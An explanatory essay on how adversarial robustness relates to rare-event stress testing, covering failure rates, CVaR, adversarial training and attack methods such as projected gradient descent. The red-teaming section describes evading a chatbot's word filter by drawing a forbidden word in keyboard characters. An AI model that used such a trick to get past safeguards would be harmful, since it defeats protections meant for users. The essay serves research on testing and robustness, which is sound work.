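# How adversarial robustness relates to stress testing against rare events in machine learning

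## What adversarial robustness and rare-event stress testing mean

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep working when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. Rare-event stress testing checks a model under conditions it will seldom meet in use, such as a flooded street for a self-driving car. Both belong to the wider study of robustness, which *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes as a model's capacity to keep its performance stable when its input data change. In the paper's example of an adversarial change, noise too faint for a human to see can lead a model to label a mole as a malignant tumour. In its example of a rare event, heavy snow in a place where it rarely snows can cover traffic signs so that they no longer look like the signs in the training photographs.

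In both cases, an unfamiliar input can cause a wrong answer, but someone searched for the noise deliberately, while the snow occurred naturally. Researchers disagree about whether this difference creates two research problems or whether one technique has two names. The answer matters to anyone who has to decide when a system is ready for use. If the problems are the same, a developer who has attacked a model thoroughly has already tested it against rare events. Otherwise, that developer may still know very little about how the model will perform in snow.

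### Failures, how often and how bad

A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a requirement that two aircraft never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A flight that breaks this rule is a failure even if nobody is hurt.

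Requirements for a chatbot are harder to write down, though a narrow task makes this easier. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had language models coach simulated patients through the diet, fasting and medication rules before a colonoscopy. An answer counted as correct only if it agreed with the hospital's written instructions and left out nothing essential. The error rate is the share of inputs from a given distribution on which the system fails, regardless of how much harm each failure causes. OpenAI's o3 gave 15 incorrect answers out of 231, an error rate of 6.5%, and Mistral Large gave 80 out of 251, or 31.9%.

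Severity is how much harm a failure does, measured on a stated scale of loss. The colonoscopy study used only two levels, and raters called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly spoil the preparation, break a medication or fasting rule, or cancel the procedure. o3 made the fewest errors, but a larger share of its errors were harmful than for any other model (11 of 17, against 37 of 114 for Mistral Large). Mistral Large still gave harmful answers more often (13.1% of its answers, against 4.3% for o3). GPT-4.1 made errors more often than o3 (in 9.2% of answers) but harmful ones slightly less often (3.6%). GPT-4.1 gave nine harmful answers and o3 gave ten, a difference too small to rank the two models by harm.

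The World Health Organization has a finer scale, with five classes from no harm to death. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) applied it to the misleading treatment steps in its test cases. Severity scores depend on people's judgement, and where two clinicians disagreed about a step, the researchers cautiously kept the more severe label. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, applied the WHO definitions to real consultations between physicians and specialists. Depending on the model, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a scale that counted only bad recommendations would have missed most of them.

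These percentages are meaningful only if we know which inputs they refer to. The distribution of inputs for which a failure probability is stated is called the reference distribution. In the colonoscopy study, conversations set in the last five days before the procedure came up twice as often as earlier ones, because patients tend to ask their questions late. Every model was less accurate on these late conversations, so a different mix of dates would have changed each model's error rate.

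### Rare events and stress tests

A rare event is an input condition or an outcome with small probability under the reference distribution. The two are easy to confuse. The self-driving car company Waymo (2026) simulates encounters with a tornado, a lion and an elephant, which are rare conditions whether or not the car handles them safely. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) mentions the accident rate of commercial aircraft. An accident is a rare outcome of a flight that may have begun normally.

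Even very unlikely language model failures can matter when a model answers many queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about harmful outputs with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A service that answers ten million queries a day should expect a one-in-a-million failure about ten times a day.

A stress test evaluates a model under deliberately hard or unusual conditions, with or without an estimate of how often they occur. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) include comparisons between subgroups, such as people with different skin types; tests on data from a shifted distribution, such as photographs with added noise; and tests that modify a single input and check whether the output changes when it should not. In a test of this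 last kind by Wu and colleagues, physicians altered details of the consultation cases without changing the right recommendation, and every model performed worse.

A stress test need not concern rare events, since skin types and noisy photographs are not rare. A test on a rare event also need not include the event's frequency. Waymo gives no frequency for the elephant, and such a figure would be hard to find.

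Such tests are useful because average accuracy doesn't show how serious a system's errors are. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system with 99% accuracy may still have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%. Its example is a self-driving car that misclassifies a can on the street. This is a failure on an edge case, but a much less serious one than misclassifying a pedestrian, and an ordinary accuracy score weights the two equally.

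### Adversarial examples and red teaming

The perturbation set is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input. For images, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a small fixed amount. An adversarial example is an input altered by a change from this set, chosen because it makes the system fail.

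The standard way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent. The attacker, who has access to the model's parameters, works out which direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The attacker then changes each pixel by a small step in that direction, pulls any pixel that has passed the allowed limit back to it, and repeats the process until the error stops growing.

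Attacks also work on physical objects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs, and printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition. The taxonomy leaves out failures that arise without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, because the literature on attacks does not cover them, so the field's scope depends on what causes a failure rather than what it looks like.

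In practice, adversarial examples can be hard to distinguish from rare inputs that occur naturally. Vassilev and colleagues recount a case study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimization, and a blurred image could also come from a poor screenshot.

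Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. It is less constrained than a search through a perturbation set, since a red team may write new inputs from scratch and may also look for unwanted behaviour that no attacker causes. For example, a team testing a chatbot might draw a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. This method has extracted harmful information from chatbots that block the word when it is written in plain English.

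### Measuring a model and changing a model

Adversarial training uses a search to find inputs that make the current model fail, then trains the model on them. In Mądry and colleagues' version, an attack searches for the worst permitted change to each training image, and the training step then adjusts the model's parameters to improve its performance on the changed images. The next round of attacks targets the adjusted model. Under the strongest attacks in the study, networks trained this way were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

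An adversarial attack is the counterpart of a stress test, because both are ways to find failures in a fixed model. Adversarial training is closer to training on rare cases, since both use difficult inputs to produce a different model. People who compare the two fields often match adversarial training with stress testing, which is a mistake because a stress test measures a model without changing it.

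The confusion is understandable, since the same inputs can serve both purposes. Waymo presents its simulated scenes both as preparation for its driving software and as a tougher safety benchmark. Using one set of scenes for both has a drawback, because once a model has learned a set of hard cases, its score on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on others. Wu and colleagues deliberately exposed two models to the public part of their medical benchmark, and both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones.

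### Four choices in any search for failures

A test involves four largely independent choices, and calling it "adversarial" or a "stress test" does not specify all of them. Separating these choices makes much of the disagreement easier to follow.

An evaluator who samples real traffic leaves the choice of inputs to chance, whereas a designer chooses them in most stress tests and an attacker chooses them in an attack. Combinations of these methods are common in engineering. For example, Corso and colleagues describe an "adversary" that can choose any disturbance in a simulated environment, but each disturbance also has a probability of occurring in the real environment. This adversary is a search procedure, so no malicious person need be involved, and the disturbance it chooses may be as ordinary as a pedestrian's path.

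The evaluator must also decide whether to report the existence of a failure, its probability, or the loss it causes. Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. All three treat failure as either present or absent, so an evaluator who wants to report loss also needs a severity scale.

The simplest search method is random sampling, in which an event with probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ ordinary runs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Guided searches try to find failures in fewer runs by following a score. In collision tests, the score is often the closest distance between the vehicle and whatever it might hit, so the search can focus on scenarios similar to near misses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier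 and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to text, giving more samples to partial outputs that seem likely to end in the event. The score only guides the search; evaluators have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, based on the risk they care about.

Once testing turns up failures, an evaluator can count them, a developer can train on them, and an operator can try to block them. Kaumenova and colleagues tried to block them. They used a second model to check each answer and replaced any answer it marked incorrect with a message telling the patient to contact a health care provider. For o3, this lowered the number of harmful answers from ten to nine.

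### An assistant for questions about medicines

Suppose that an assistant answers questions about medicines, and that the reference distribution is its ordinary traffic. Nearly all of the questions are routine, such as whether to take a tablet with food. One in a thousand is unusual, such as a question from a transplant patient who has just received a new prescription. Suppose also that someone has crafted a string of characters that nobody would send by chance and that always makes the assistant give dangerous advice.

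| Input | Share of traffic | Chance of failure | Loss per failure | Expected failures in 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 99.9% | 1% | 1 | 999 |
| Unusual question | 0.1% | 1% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Crafted string | 0% | 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

The error rate is 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 1%, which is 1%. Severe failures, those with a loss of 10,000, have a probability of 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 queries. An evaluator who samples 1,000 queries at random should see about ten failures, but has only about a 1% chance of seeing a severe one. At a million queries a day, the assistant would still produce about ten severe failures daily.

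A stress test made up only of unusual questions would find a severe failure about once in 100 tries. If it reported only an error rate, the rate would be 1%, the same as for routine questions, and the assistant would seem to handle both equally well. An attack that found the crafted string would prove that a severe failure exists, even though that failure has zero probability under the reference distribution. If somebody posts the string online and others try it, the probability of that failure in actual traffic is no longer zero, and the old reference distribution no longer describes what people send.

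## Worst case, average and tail: how the measures relate

The medicine assistant fails on 1% of its queries, does severe harm on one query in 100,000, and always fails on a string that nobody sends by chance. An evaluator who knows one of these facts can't infer the other two. Each field summarizes a model's losses in a different number, and some failures that largely determine one number have no effect on another.

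Let x be an input, y the correct response to it, and ℓ(x, y) the model's nonnegative loss on x. D is the reference distribution, and E[...] is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from D.

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | E[ℓ(x, y)] | Average loss |
| Failure probability | E[F(x, y)] | Share of inputs on which the model fails |
| Local adversarial risk | E[max of ℓ(x′, y) over x′ in N(x)] | Average loss after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input |
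| Worst-case risk | max of ℓ(x, y) over the support of D | Highest loss on any input that can occur |
| CVaR at level a | min over w of { w + E[(ℓ(x, y) − w)⁺] / a } | Average loss over the worst fraction a of outcomes |

F(x, y) equals 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. N(x), the neighbourhood of x, is the set of inputs x′ that an attacker can reach from x with a permitted change. The support of D is roughly the set of inputs that can occur. In the formula for conditional value at risk (CVaR), w is a trial threshold, and the plus sign turns negative differences into zero, so only losses above w count. If no input attains the highest value, "max" means the supremum, the smallest number that no loss exceeds.

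Failure probability is the expected loss when every failure counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Expected loss becomes much harder to estimate when some failures are far more severe than others. For the assistant without its crafted string, expected loss is 0.00999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 10,000, or about 0.11, and about 90% of that comes from one query in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 queries will usually give an estimate of about 0.01, but a sample that happens to include a severe failure will give about 10. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that the variance of such an estimate may be arbitrarily large if losses have no upper limit.

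### Adversarial risk as a proxy for the worst case

When even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable, a low average risk isn't enough, so developers want to know the worst-case risk. They usually can't compute it. Searching the whole input space can take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It would also require knowing which inputs can occur and the right response to each, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

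Uesato and colleagues treat local adversarial risk as a more tractable proxy for worst-case risk. The search starts from an input whose correct response is known and stays close enough for that response to remain correct, so an attacker can use standard methods such as projected gradient descent. They define the neighbourhood N(x) to contain only inputs from the support of D. The highest loss in one neighbourhood therefore cannot exceed the highest loss in the whole support, and neither can the average of these local maxima, so local adversarial risk is a lower bound on worst-case risk.

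Many attacks in practice don't meet this condition. If an attacker can add any faint noise to a photograph, some of the altered photographs may never occur under D. The adversarial risk can then be higher than the worst-case risk defined in the table.

Evaluators can rarely compute local adversarial risk exactly either. They run a particular attack and report the loss it causes, which can't exceed the true maximum but falls below it if the attack misses the worst input in a neighbourhood. Uesato and colleagues call this shortfall the model's obscurity to that attack. Sampling error can make an average over random test inputs too high or too low, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The shortfall from a weak attack, however, always makes the model look safer than it is, and testing more inputs doesn't reduce it.

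Weak attacks can greatly overstate a model's worst-case accuracy. Uesato and colleagues retested several published defences with stronger attacks. One of these needs no gradients because it makes small random changes to the pixels and measures how the model's output changes. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them, fell on CIFAR10 from 75% under the earlier kind of attack to at most 10% under the gradient-free one. Another defence, which had won a competition, fell from 75% to 0% on ImageNet photographs once the attack treated the cleaning step and the classifier as a single network. Adversarial training held up much better. Against it, projected gradient descent failed and the gradient-free attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

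### CVaR as a game against an adversary

Investors use CVaR to judge how bad their worst losses are. According to *Risk averse non-stationary multi-armed bandits* (2021), typical choices are the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of outcomes. (Many papers label these levels 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Here, a is always the size of the tail.)

For the medicine assistant, the worst 0.1% of 100,000 queries is 100 queries, one with a loss of 10,000 and 99 with a loss of 1. Their average loss is 10,099/100, or about 101. The formula in the table gives the same result with w = 1, since 1 + 0.00001 × 9,999/0.001 = 100.99. The best choice of w is the loss at which the tail begins, which financial analysts call the value at risk. Here it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the severe failures were a hundred times worse.

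CVaR can also be read as the result of a game. Suppose an adversary may change how often each outcome occurs, by multiplying its probability by a weight ξ. No weight may be negative or greater than 1/a, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. As Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) explain in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, the highest expected loss that this adversary can cause is exactly the CVaR:

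CVaR at level a = max over ξ of E[ξ · ℓ(x, y)], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/a and E[ξ] = 1

The adversary cannot do better than the CVaR. Because the weights average 1, E[ξℓ] = w + E[ξ(ℓ − w)] for any threshold w. Replacing the negative differences with zero and raising every weight to its maximum, 1/a, cannot decrease the right-hand side, so E[ξℓ] is at most w + E[(ℓ − w)⁺]/a. This bound holds for every w, and its minimum over w is the CVaR.

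To reach it, the adversary gives a weight of 1/a to every outcome with a loss above the value at risk, and zero to every outcome with a loss below it. Outcomes with a loss exactly at the value at risk get whatever weight brings the total probability to 1. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) explains why a suitable weight between 0 and 1/a always exists: the outcomes above the value at risk have a combined probability of at most a, and adding those exactly at it brings the total to at least a.

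In the assistant's case, 1/a is 1,000. The adversary raises severe failures from one query in 100,000 to one in 100 and makes the other 99% mild failures. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 1, which is again 100.99. The adversary cannot use the crafted string, because its probability is zero and remains zero when multiplied by 1,000. A tail measure is thus a game against an adversary who can make rare inputs common but cannot introduce new ones.

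| Worst fraction a | Largest weight 1/a | CVaR of the assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 100 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 101 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,001 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10,000 |

When a is 100%, the adversary can't change anything, so the CVaR equals the mean loss. The CVaR rises as a falls, and reaches the maximum loss of 10,000 by the time a is 0.001%.

Strictly, this adversary reweights outcomes, which is more powerful than reweighting questions. If the assistant's answers involve chance, the same question may get a safe or a dangerous answer, and an adversary who controls outcomes also chooses which one occurs. Suppose instead that the adversary can choose only the questions, and each unusual question has a 1% chance of a dangerous answer. Even if every question were unusual, 99% of the answers would be fine, so the expected loss could not exceed 100. That is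 very close to the CVaR of the worst 0.1%, but the CVaR of the worst 0.001% is 10,000, while the expected loss under this adversary is still only 100. Evaluators who use CVaR on a model with random outputs should say which adversary they mean.

Tail measures such as CVaR also need a severity scale. If every failure has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0, the CVaR of the worst fraction a of cases is the smaller of t/a and 1, where t is the failure probability. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for perturbations of a single input, but it also applies to the assistant's traffic. If t is 1%, the CVaR of the worst 0.1% is 1, even if none of the assistant's failures did any harm.

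Chow and colleagues extend the game to sequences of events, such as the steps of a car journey. The adversary may multiply the probability of each step by a weight, but the product of the weights along any one path may not exceed 1/a. If 1/a is 1,000, the adversary could make one event 1,000 times more likely or make each of three successive events ten times more likely. This limit rules out the very pessimistic case in which the worst happens at every step. It also gives developers another reason to minimize CVaR, since doing so protects them against limited errors in their probability estimates.

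### Reweighting inputs and moving them

Both fields can state their aims as distributionally robust optimization, which means choosing the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in some set. For CVaR, the set consists of the permitted reweightings of D. For local adversarial risk, it consists of the distributions an adversary can produce by moving each input at most a fixed distance. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the two ways of writing adversarial risk agree if the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values.

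Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove a similar equivalence for binary classifiers. They also warn that researchers have no agreed definition of adversarial risk. Published definitions differ in details such as whether the attacker may randomize its response to a given input, and carelessness about these details has led to incorrect proofs.

A reweighting adversary can send the assistant more questions from transplant patients but can't change their wording. A moving adversary can edit every question slightly, perhaps into something no patient would ask, but has no control over how many come from transplant patients. In general, neither can reproduce the other's changes, so a good result against one doesn't limit the damage the other can do.

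A developer worried about both can model them with a single adversary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) does this for estimation problems with quadratic losses by minimizing the highest CVaR over all distributions within a set distance of the reference distribution.

Developers can also weaken the adversary. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes an adversary that controls only a share s of the probability. The worst expected loss is then (1 − s) times the mean plus s times the CVaR. If the adversary controlled a tenth of the assistant's traffic, the worst expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 101, or about 10.2.

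### Objectives between the average and the maximum

Machine learning researchers have mostly studied measures between the average and the worst case one image at a time. They choose a distribution over perturbations, such as uniform random noise within the attacker's limit, summarize each image's loss over that distribution, and average the results across images. An ordinary average over the noise may miss small regions where the model does badly, while the maximum may depend on a perturbation that would almost never occur.

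Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, bridge the two with an exponent q. They raise each loss to the power q, average the results and take the q-th root:

(E[ℓ(x + δ, y)^q])^(1/q), where δ is a random perturbation and the average is over δ

At q = 1, the formula gives the average loss under random noise. As q grows, large losses count for more. If the loss is smooth, only the largest matters in the limit. Applied to the medicine assistant's traffic instead of noise, the formula gives 0.11 at q = 1, about 32 at q = 2, and about 3,160 at q = 10.

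Random sampling works poorly at high q because a few perturbations with very high losses dominate the result. Rice and colleagues therefore start from random noise and gradually shift their sampling towards perturbations with higher losses. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR10 network at q = 1,000, this method gave an estimate of 4.99, whereas random sampling gave 1.22.

The choice of q also changed which network had the lower loss. Under plain random noise, the ordinary network had a lower loss than an adversarially trained one (0.45 against 0.73), but at q = 100 its loss was much higher (2.72 against 0.74). An attack raised the losses to 18.14 and 1.41 respectively, so for the ordinary network even the loss at q = 1,000 was far below the worst case. Either the worst perturbations make up an extremely small share of the permitted ones, or the sampler missed some of them.

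Rice and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits on this objective at q = 1,000. The loss under attack was 1.65 with the improved sampling and 3.49 with random sampling. Adversarial training did far better, at 0.27. Training on the q = 1,000 objective was difficult on CIFAR10 because of the number of samples needed.

The value of q has no obvious meaning, so a developer has little basis for choosing 10 over 100. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a tolerance ρ, the share of perturbations that the developer is willing to ignore. For each image, the objective is again the value at risk, which is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of perturbations. If the loss only records right or wrong, an image counts as a failure when more than a share ρ of its perturbations cause an error. Since value at risk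 is hard to minimize directly, the paper's algorithm minimizes the CVaR of the worst share ρ of perturbations, which is never smaller than the value at risk.

On CIFAR10, their network correctly classified 88.6% of images under at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 82.9% for the best adversarially trained network. Their network also lost little accuracy on unaltered images, scoring 93.8% against 94.4% for ordinary training. Under attack, however, its accuracy was 0.7%, while adversarially trained networks reached up to 50%. Ignoring the remaining 1% of random perturbations had left almost every image open to attack.

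### Later work on the middle ground

Bungert and colleagues found a flaw in this objective. A classifier can get an image wrong and still incur no loss, as long as it classifies nearly all perturbed versions of the image correctly. The original image is a single point among infinitely many perturbations, so an error there doesn't affect the loss. One of the objective's main attractions was that it would lead from ordinary training to adversarial training as ρ changes, but because of this flaw it doesn't necessarily do so. They fix this by counting an image as a failure if the classifier gets the original wrong or gets more than the tolerated share of perturbations wrong.

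Relaxing the worst case doesn't always make learning easy. A standard result in learning theory is that a learner can find a nearly optimal classifier from enough examples if the set of candidate classifiers has finite VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set is. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that, for one natural relaxation of the worst-case loss, finite VC dimension is not enough if the learner must choose from that set.

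Comparisons between training methods also depend on whether researchers count images that the model misclassified before any perturbation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*PRBench*, 2025) trained 229 models and found that adversarial training usually gave better robustness to random noise than methods designed for that purpose. They excluded the images that were already misclassified, and they note that Robey and colleagues' code included them, which they consider a possible inconsistency.

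On CIFAR10, standard adversarial training kept 98.0% of the initially correct images correct under at least 99% of perturbations, and CVaR training kept 92.6%. But the adversarially trained network had fewer correct images to begin with (83.8%, against 89.9%). Multiplying the two figures for each network gives nearly equal shares of all images, about 82% for adversarial training and 83% for CVaR training. At this noise level, the advantage of adversarial training therefore depends on whether the percentage is taken over initially correct images or all images. Under noise four times as strong, adversarial training was clearly ahead by either count.

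The two kinds of robustness differ more sharply under a newer method. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses an attack to find difficult perturbations, then gives the most extreme ones less weight during training. On the same CIFAR10 network, switching from standard adversarial training to this method raised robustness to the strongest random noise tested from 77.0% to 80.6%, but lowered accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. Both methods train on the results of an attack, so using an adversarial search does not by itself determine which kind of robustness a model gains.

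### Failures with negligible probability

As a and ρ shrink towards zero, or q grows without limit, all of these objectives approach the essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss has zero probability of exceeding. Adversarial robustness differs even from this extreme form of rare-event testing. As Robey and colleagues note, the essential supremum can be lower than the true supremum, because it leaves out any set of failures whose total probability is zero. It also depends on the reference distribution, as *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization* (2021) emphasizes, whereas the maximum over an attacker's perturbation set doesn't depend on how often anyone uses each perturbation.

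Suppose the crafted string caused a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 10,000. The highest loss an attacker could cause would be a hundred times greater. But the string never occurs in ordinary traffic, so the assistant's mean loss would still be 0.11, the CVaR of the worst 0.1% would still be 101, and the CVaR at every other level would be unchanged.

For images, there is sometimes no gap between the tail and the worst case. If the loss changes smoothly as the pixels change, a perturbation with a high loss is surrounded by others with almost the same loss, and that whole region has positive probability under uniform noise. This is why Rice and colleagues assume a smooth loss. The reasoning doesn't apply to a loss that only records right or wrong, because that loss isn't smooth. It also isn't guaranteed to hold for text, where changing one character can turn a harmless message into one that makes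 the model fail.

Even when the limits agree, a model that tolerates a tiny share of failures can be very different from one that tolerates none. Robey and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers that separate two normally distributed classes. As the number of dimensions grows, the extra error from demanding robustness shrinks towards zero for any fixed ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0. A developer can therefore make ρ as small as they like and still avoid the extra error of full adversarial robustness in high dimensions, but the model won't have the protection that full robustness gives.

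A very small positive probability raises the same difficulty in practice. If one query in a trillion contained the string and caused a loss of 1,000,000, the assistant's mean loss would rise by 0.000001 and the CVaR of the worst 0.1% by about 0.001. The CVaR would reach 1,000,000 only if it were computed over the worst trillionth of outcomes. At a million queries a day, the assistant would take about 2,700 years to receive a trillion.

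## One problem, nested problems or separate problems: the arguments

Researchers can accept all of this mathematics and still disagree about how the two fields relate. One view is that adversarial robustness and rare-event stress testing are a single problem. A second is that they are nested, with rare events the easier part of a larger adversarial problem, so solving the larger problem solves both. A third is that they are separate, and each field needs its own tests and remedies. Work by the same researcher can fit different views. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning, co-wrote one paper that supports nesting and another that lists the two problems separately.

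### Identity: the same search for failures

The argument that the two fields address one problem has three premises: both look for inputs on which a system fails, both use the same methods to find them, and both train the system on them. The people closest to this view use attacks to prevent accidents. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how to ensure that a powerful system never fails catastrophically, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. One of his answers was adversarial training on inputs that cause a catastrophe. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on his work. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried adversarial training on a text generator that had to avoid describing injuries.

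The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes precise the idea that both fields look for failing inputs. A red team's process for producing inputs defines a probability distribution, just as ordinary traffic does. The chance that the red team's next input causes a catastrophe is a failure probability under that distribution. An attack and a sample of traffic would then differ only in the distribution they come from.

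This works only if the distribution stays fixed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that attackers who choose a procedure without regard to the defender's model do define a distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. But if the procedure depends on the model's parameters, the inputs change with each new version of the model, whereas snowfall doesn't depend on a car's software.

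The two fields share methods, as Corso and colleagues' simulated "adversary" shows, but they can do so without sharing a problem. Training an image classifier and attacking it are different tasks, even though both can be done by following the gradient of its error, downwards in training and upwards in an attack. Problems differ when different things count as solving them. An attacker needs only one failure, whereas an operator worried about rare events may need to know how often failures happen.

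Training on the failures also achieves less than the argument requires. Christiano warned that an adversary will probably miss some failures however hard it searches, and imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more.

Christiano wanted to remove malign failures, in which a system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, although attackers could exploit them much as they exploit flaws in ordinary software. Researchers who study adversarial images count a misread road sign as a failure, but it would usually be benign in Christiano's sense. The two projects can therefore use the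 same training loop to try to remove different failures.

### Nesting and the inputs an attacker may choose

The nesting argument uses three sets: F, the inputs that can make the system fail; R, the inputs that can occur in use; and A, the inputs an attacker may choose. If A contains all of R, and no input in A belongs to F, then no input in R belongs to F. The failure probability is then zero under every distribution on R, so nobody has to estimate how often any input occurs.

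Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion times from one that never fails, since a million tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An adversary might find the difference, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason to attack even systems that may never face an attacker. If a powerful adversary can't make a system fail, Carlini and colleagues regard that as strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either.

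The conclusion no longer follows if A leaves out part of R. Suppose that an attacker has searched A thoroughly and that it contains no failures. Then all we know about an input x drawn from the reference distribution is:

P(x is in F) = P(x is in F but not in A) ≤ P(x is not in A)

Suppose the medicine assistant never failed on a routine question, however an attacker reworded it. Routine questions make up 99.9% of its traffic, so its failure probability would be at most 0.1%. But all of its severe failures occur on the unusual questions that make up the other 0.1%, and the attack would provide no assurance about those.

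Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier for handwritten digits, which nobody had managed to break within its perturbation set of small changes to each pixel. When they let an attack change the background without limit while leaving the digit legible, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, which required no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and succeeded after a median of six tries. Robustness to small pixel changes therefore did not cover even ordinary accidents in handwriting, such as a stray pen stroke.

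*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same complaint about images in general, that a limit on the size of a perturbation doesn't capture how scenes vary in nature. It proposes training against models of natural variation instead. Carlini and colleagues also accept that robustness to small changes doesn't imply robustness to more realistic attacks. But they think a system that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too.

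Weak attacks are a problem even when A is large enough. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that looked strong until later researchers attacked them properly.

The argument also applies only to systems that never fail. A developer who cuts failures under attack from 60% to 50% may also raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues found that many defences raised it. They describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker exploits these errors by sending unaltered inputs and waiting for a mistake.

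Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning safety researcher, called robustness to tail risks "a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness" in the Alignment Newsletter. If a system becomes unreliable in extreme situations, anything optimizing against it can exploit the weakness, so a system that still fails by chance isn't secure. This argument holds as long as the attacker can bring about those situations. But solving the simpler problem may not help solve the harder one. A developer could make a car safe in snow by collecting more footage of snow, and the car might be just as easy to fool with stickers.

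In a later essay, Hendrycks and a co-author called adversarial robustness necessary for "extreme and worst-case reliability" and recommended making minimal assumptions about the adversary. Fewer assumptions make A larger, as the nesting argument requires, but they also make the search much harder.

A model that rarely fails on random inputs can still be vulnerable to attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe a synthetic dataset on which an adversary can reliably find errors even in a model that fails on fewer than one random input in 100 million. Game-playing programs are a less artificial example. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), even those with superhuman skill are highly vulnerable to adversaries.

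Computer scientists had similar arguments long before this. Some hoped that a network built to survive arbitrary faults in its machines would also resist attackers, which Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, considers an oversimplification. Such networks usually tolerate only a limited number of faulty machines at once, and an attacker who finds one software flaw can use it on every machine that runs the same program. Conversely, Anderson and Needham suggested in the mid-1990s, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, that designing for a malicious opponent might give insights into coping with ordinary faults. This claim is weaker than saying the problems are nested, but easier to defend.

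### Reasons to keep the fields apart

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, and lists tail risks and adversaries as separate problems under robustness. Tail risks are unpredictable accidents, whereas adversaries craft deceptive threats. A self-driving car may encounter a stop sign that is tilted, partly hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, without anyone trying to fool it. A malware author deliberately changes the software so that a detector will miss it.

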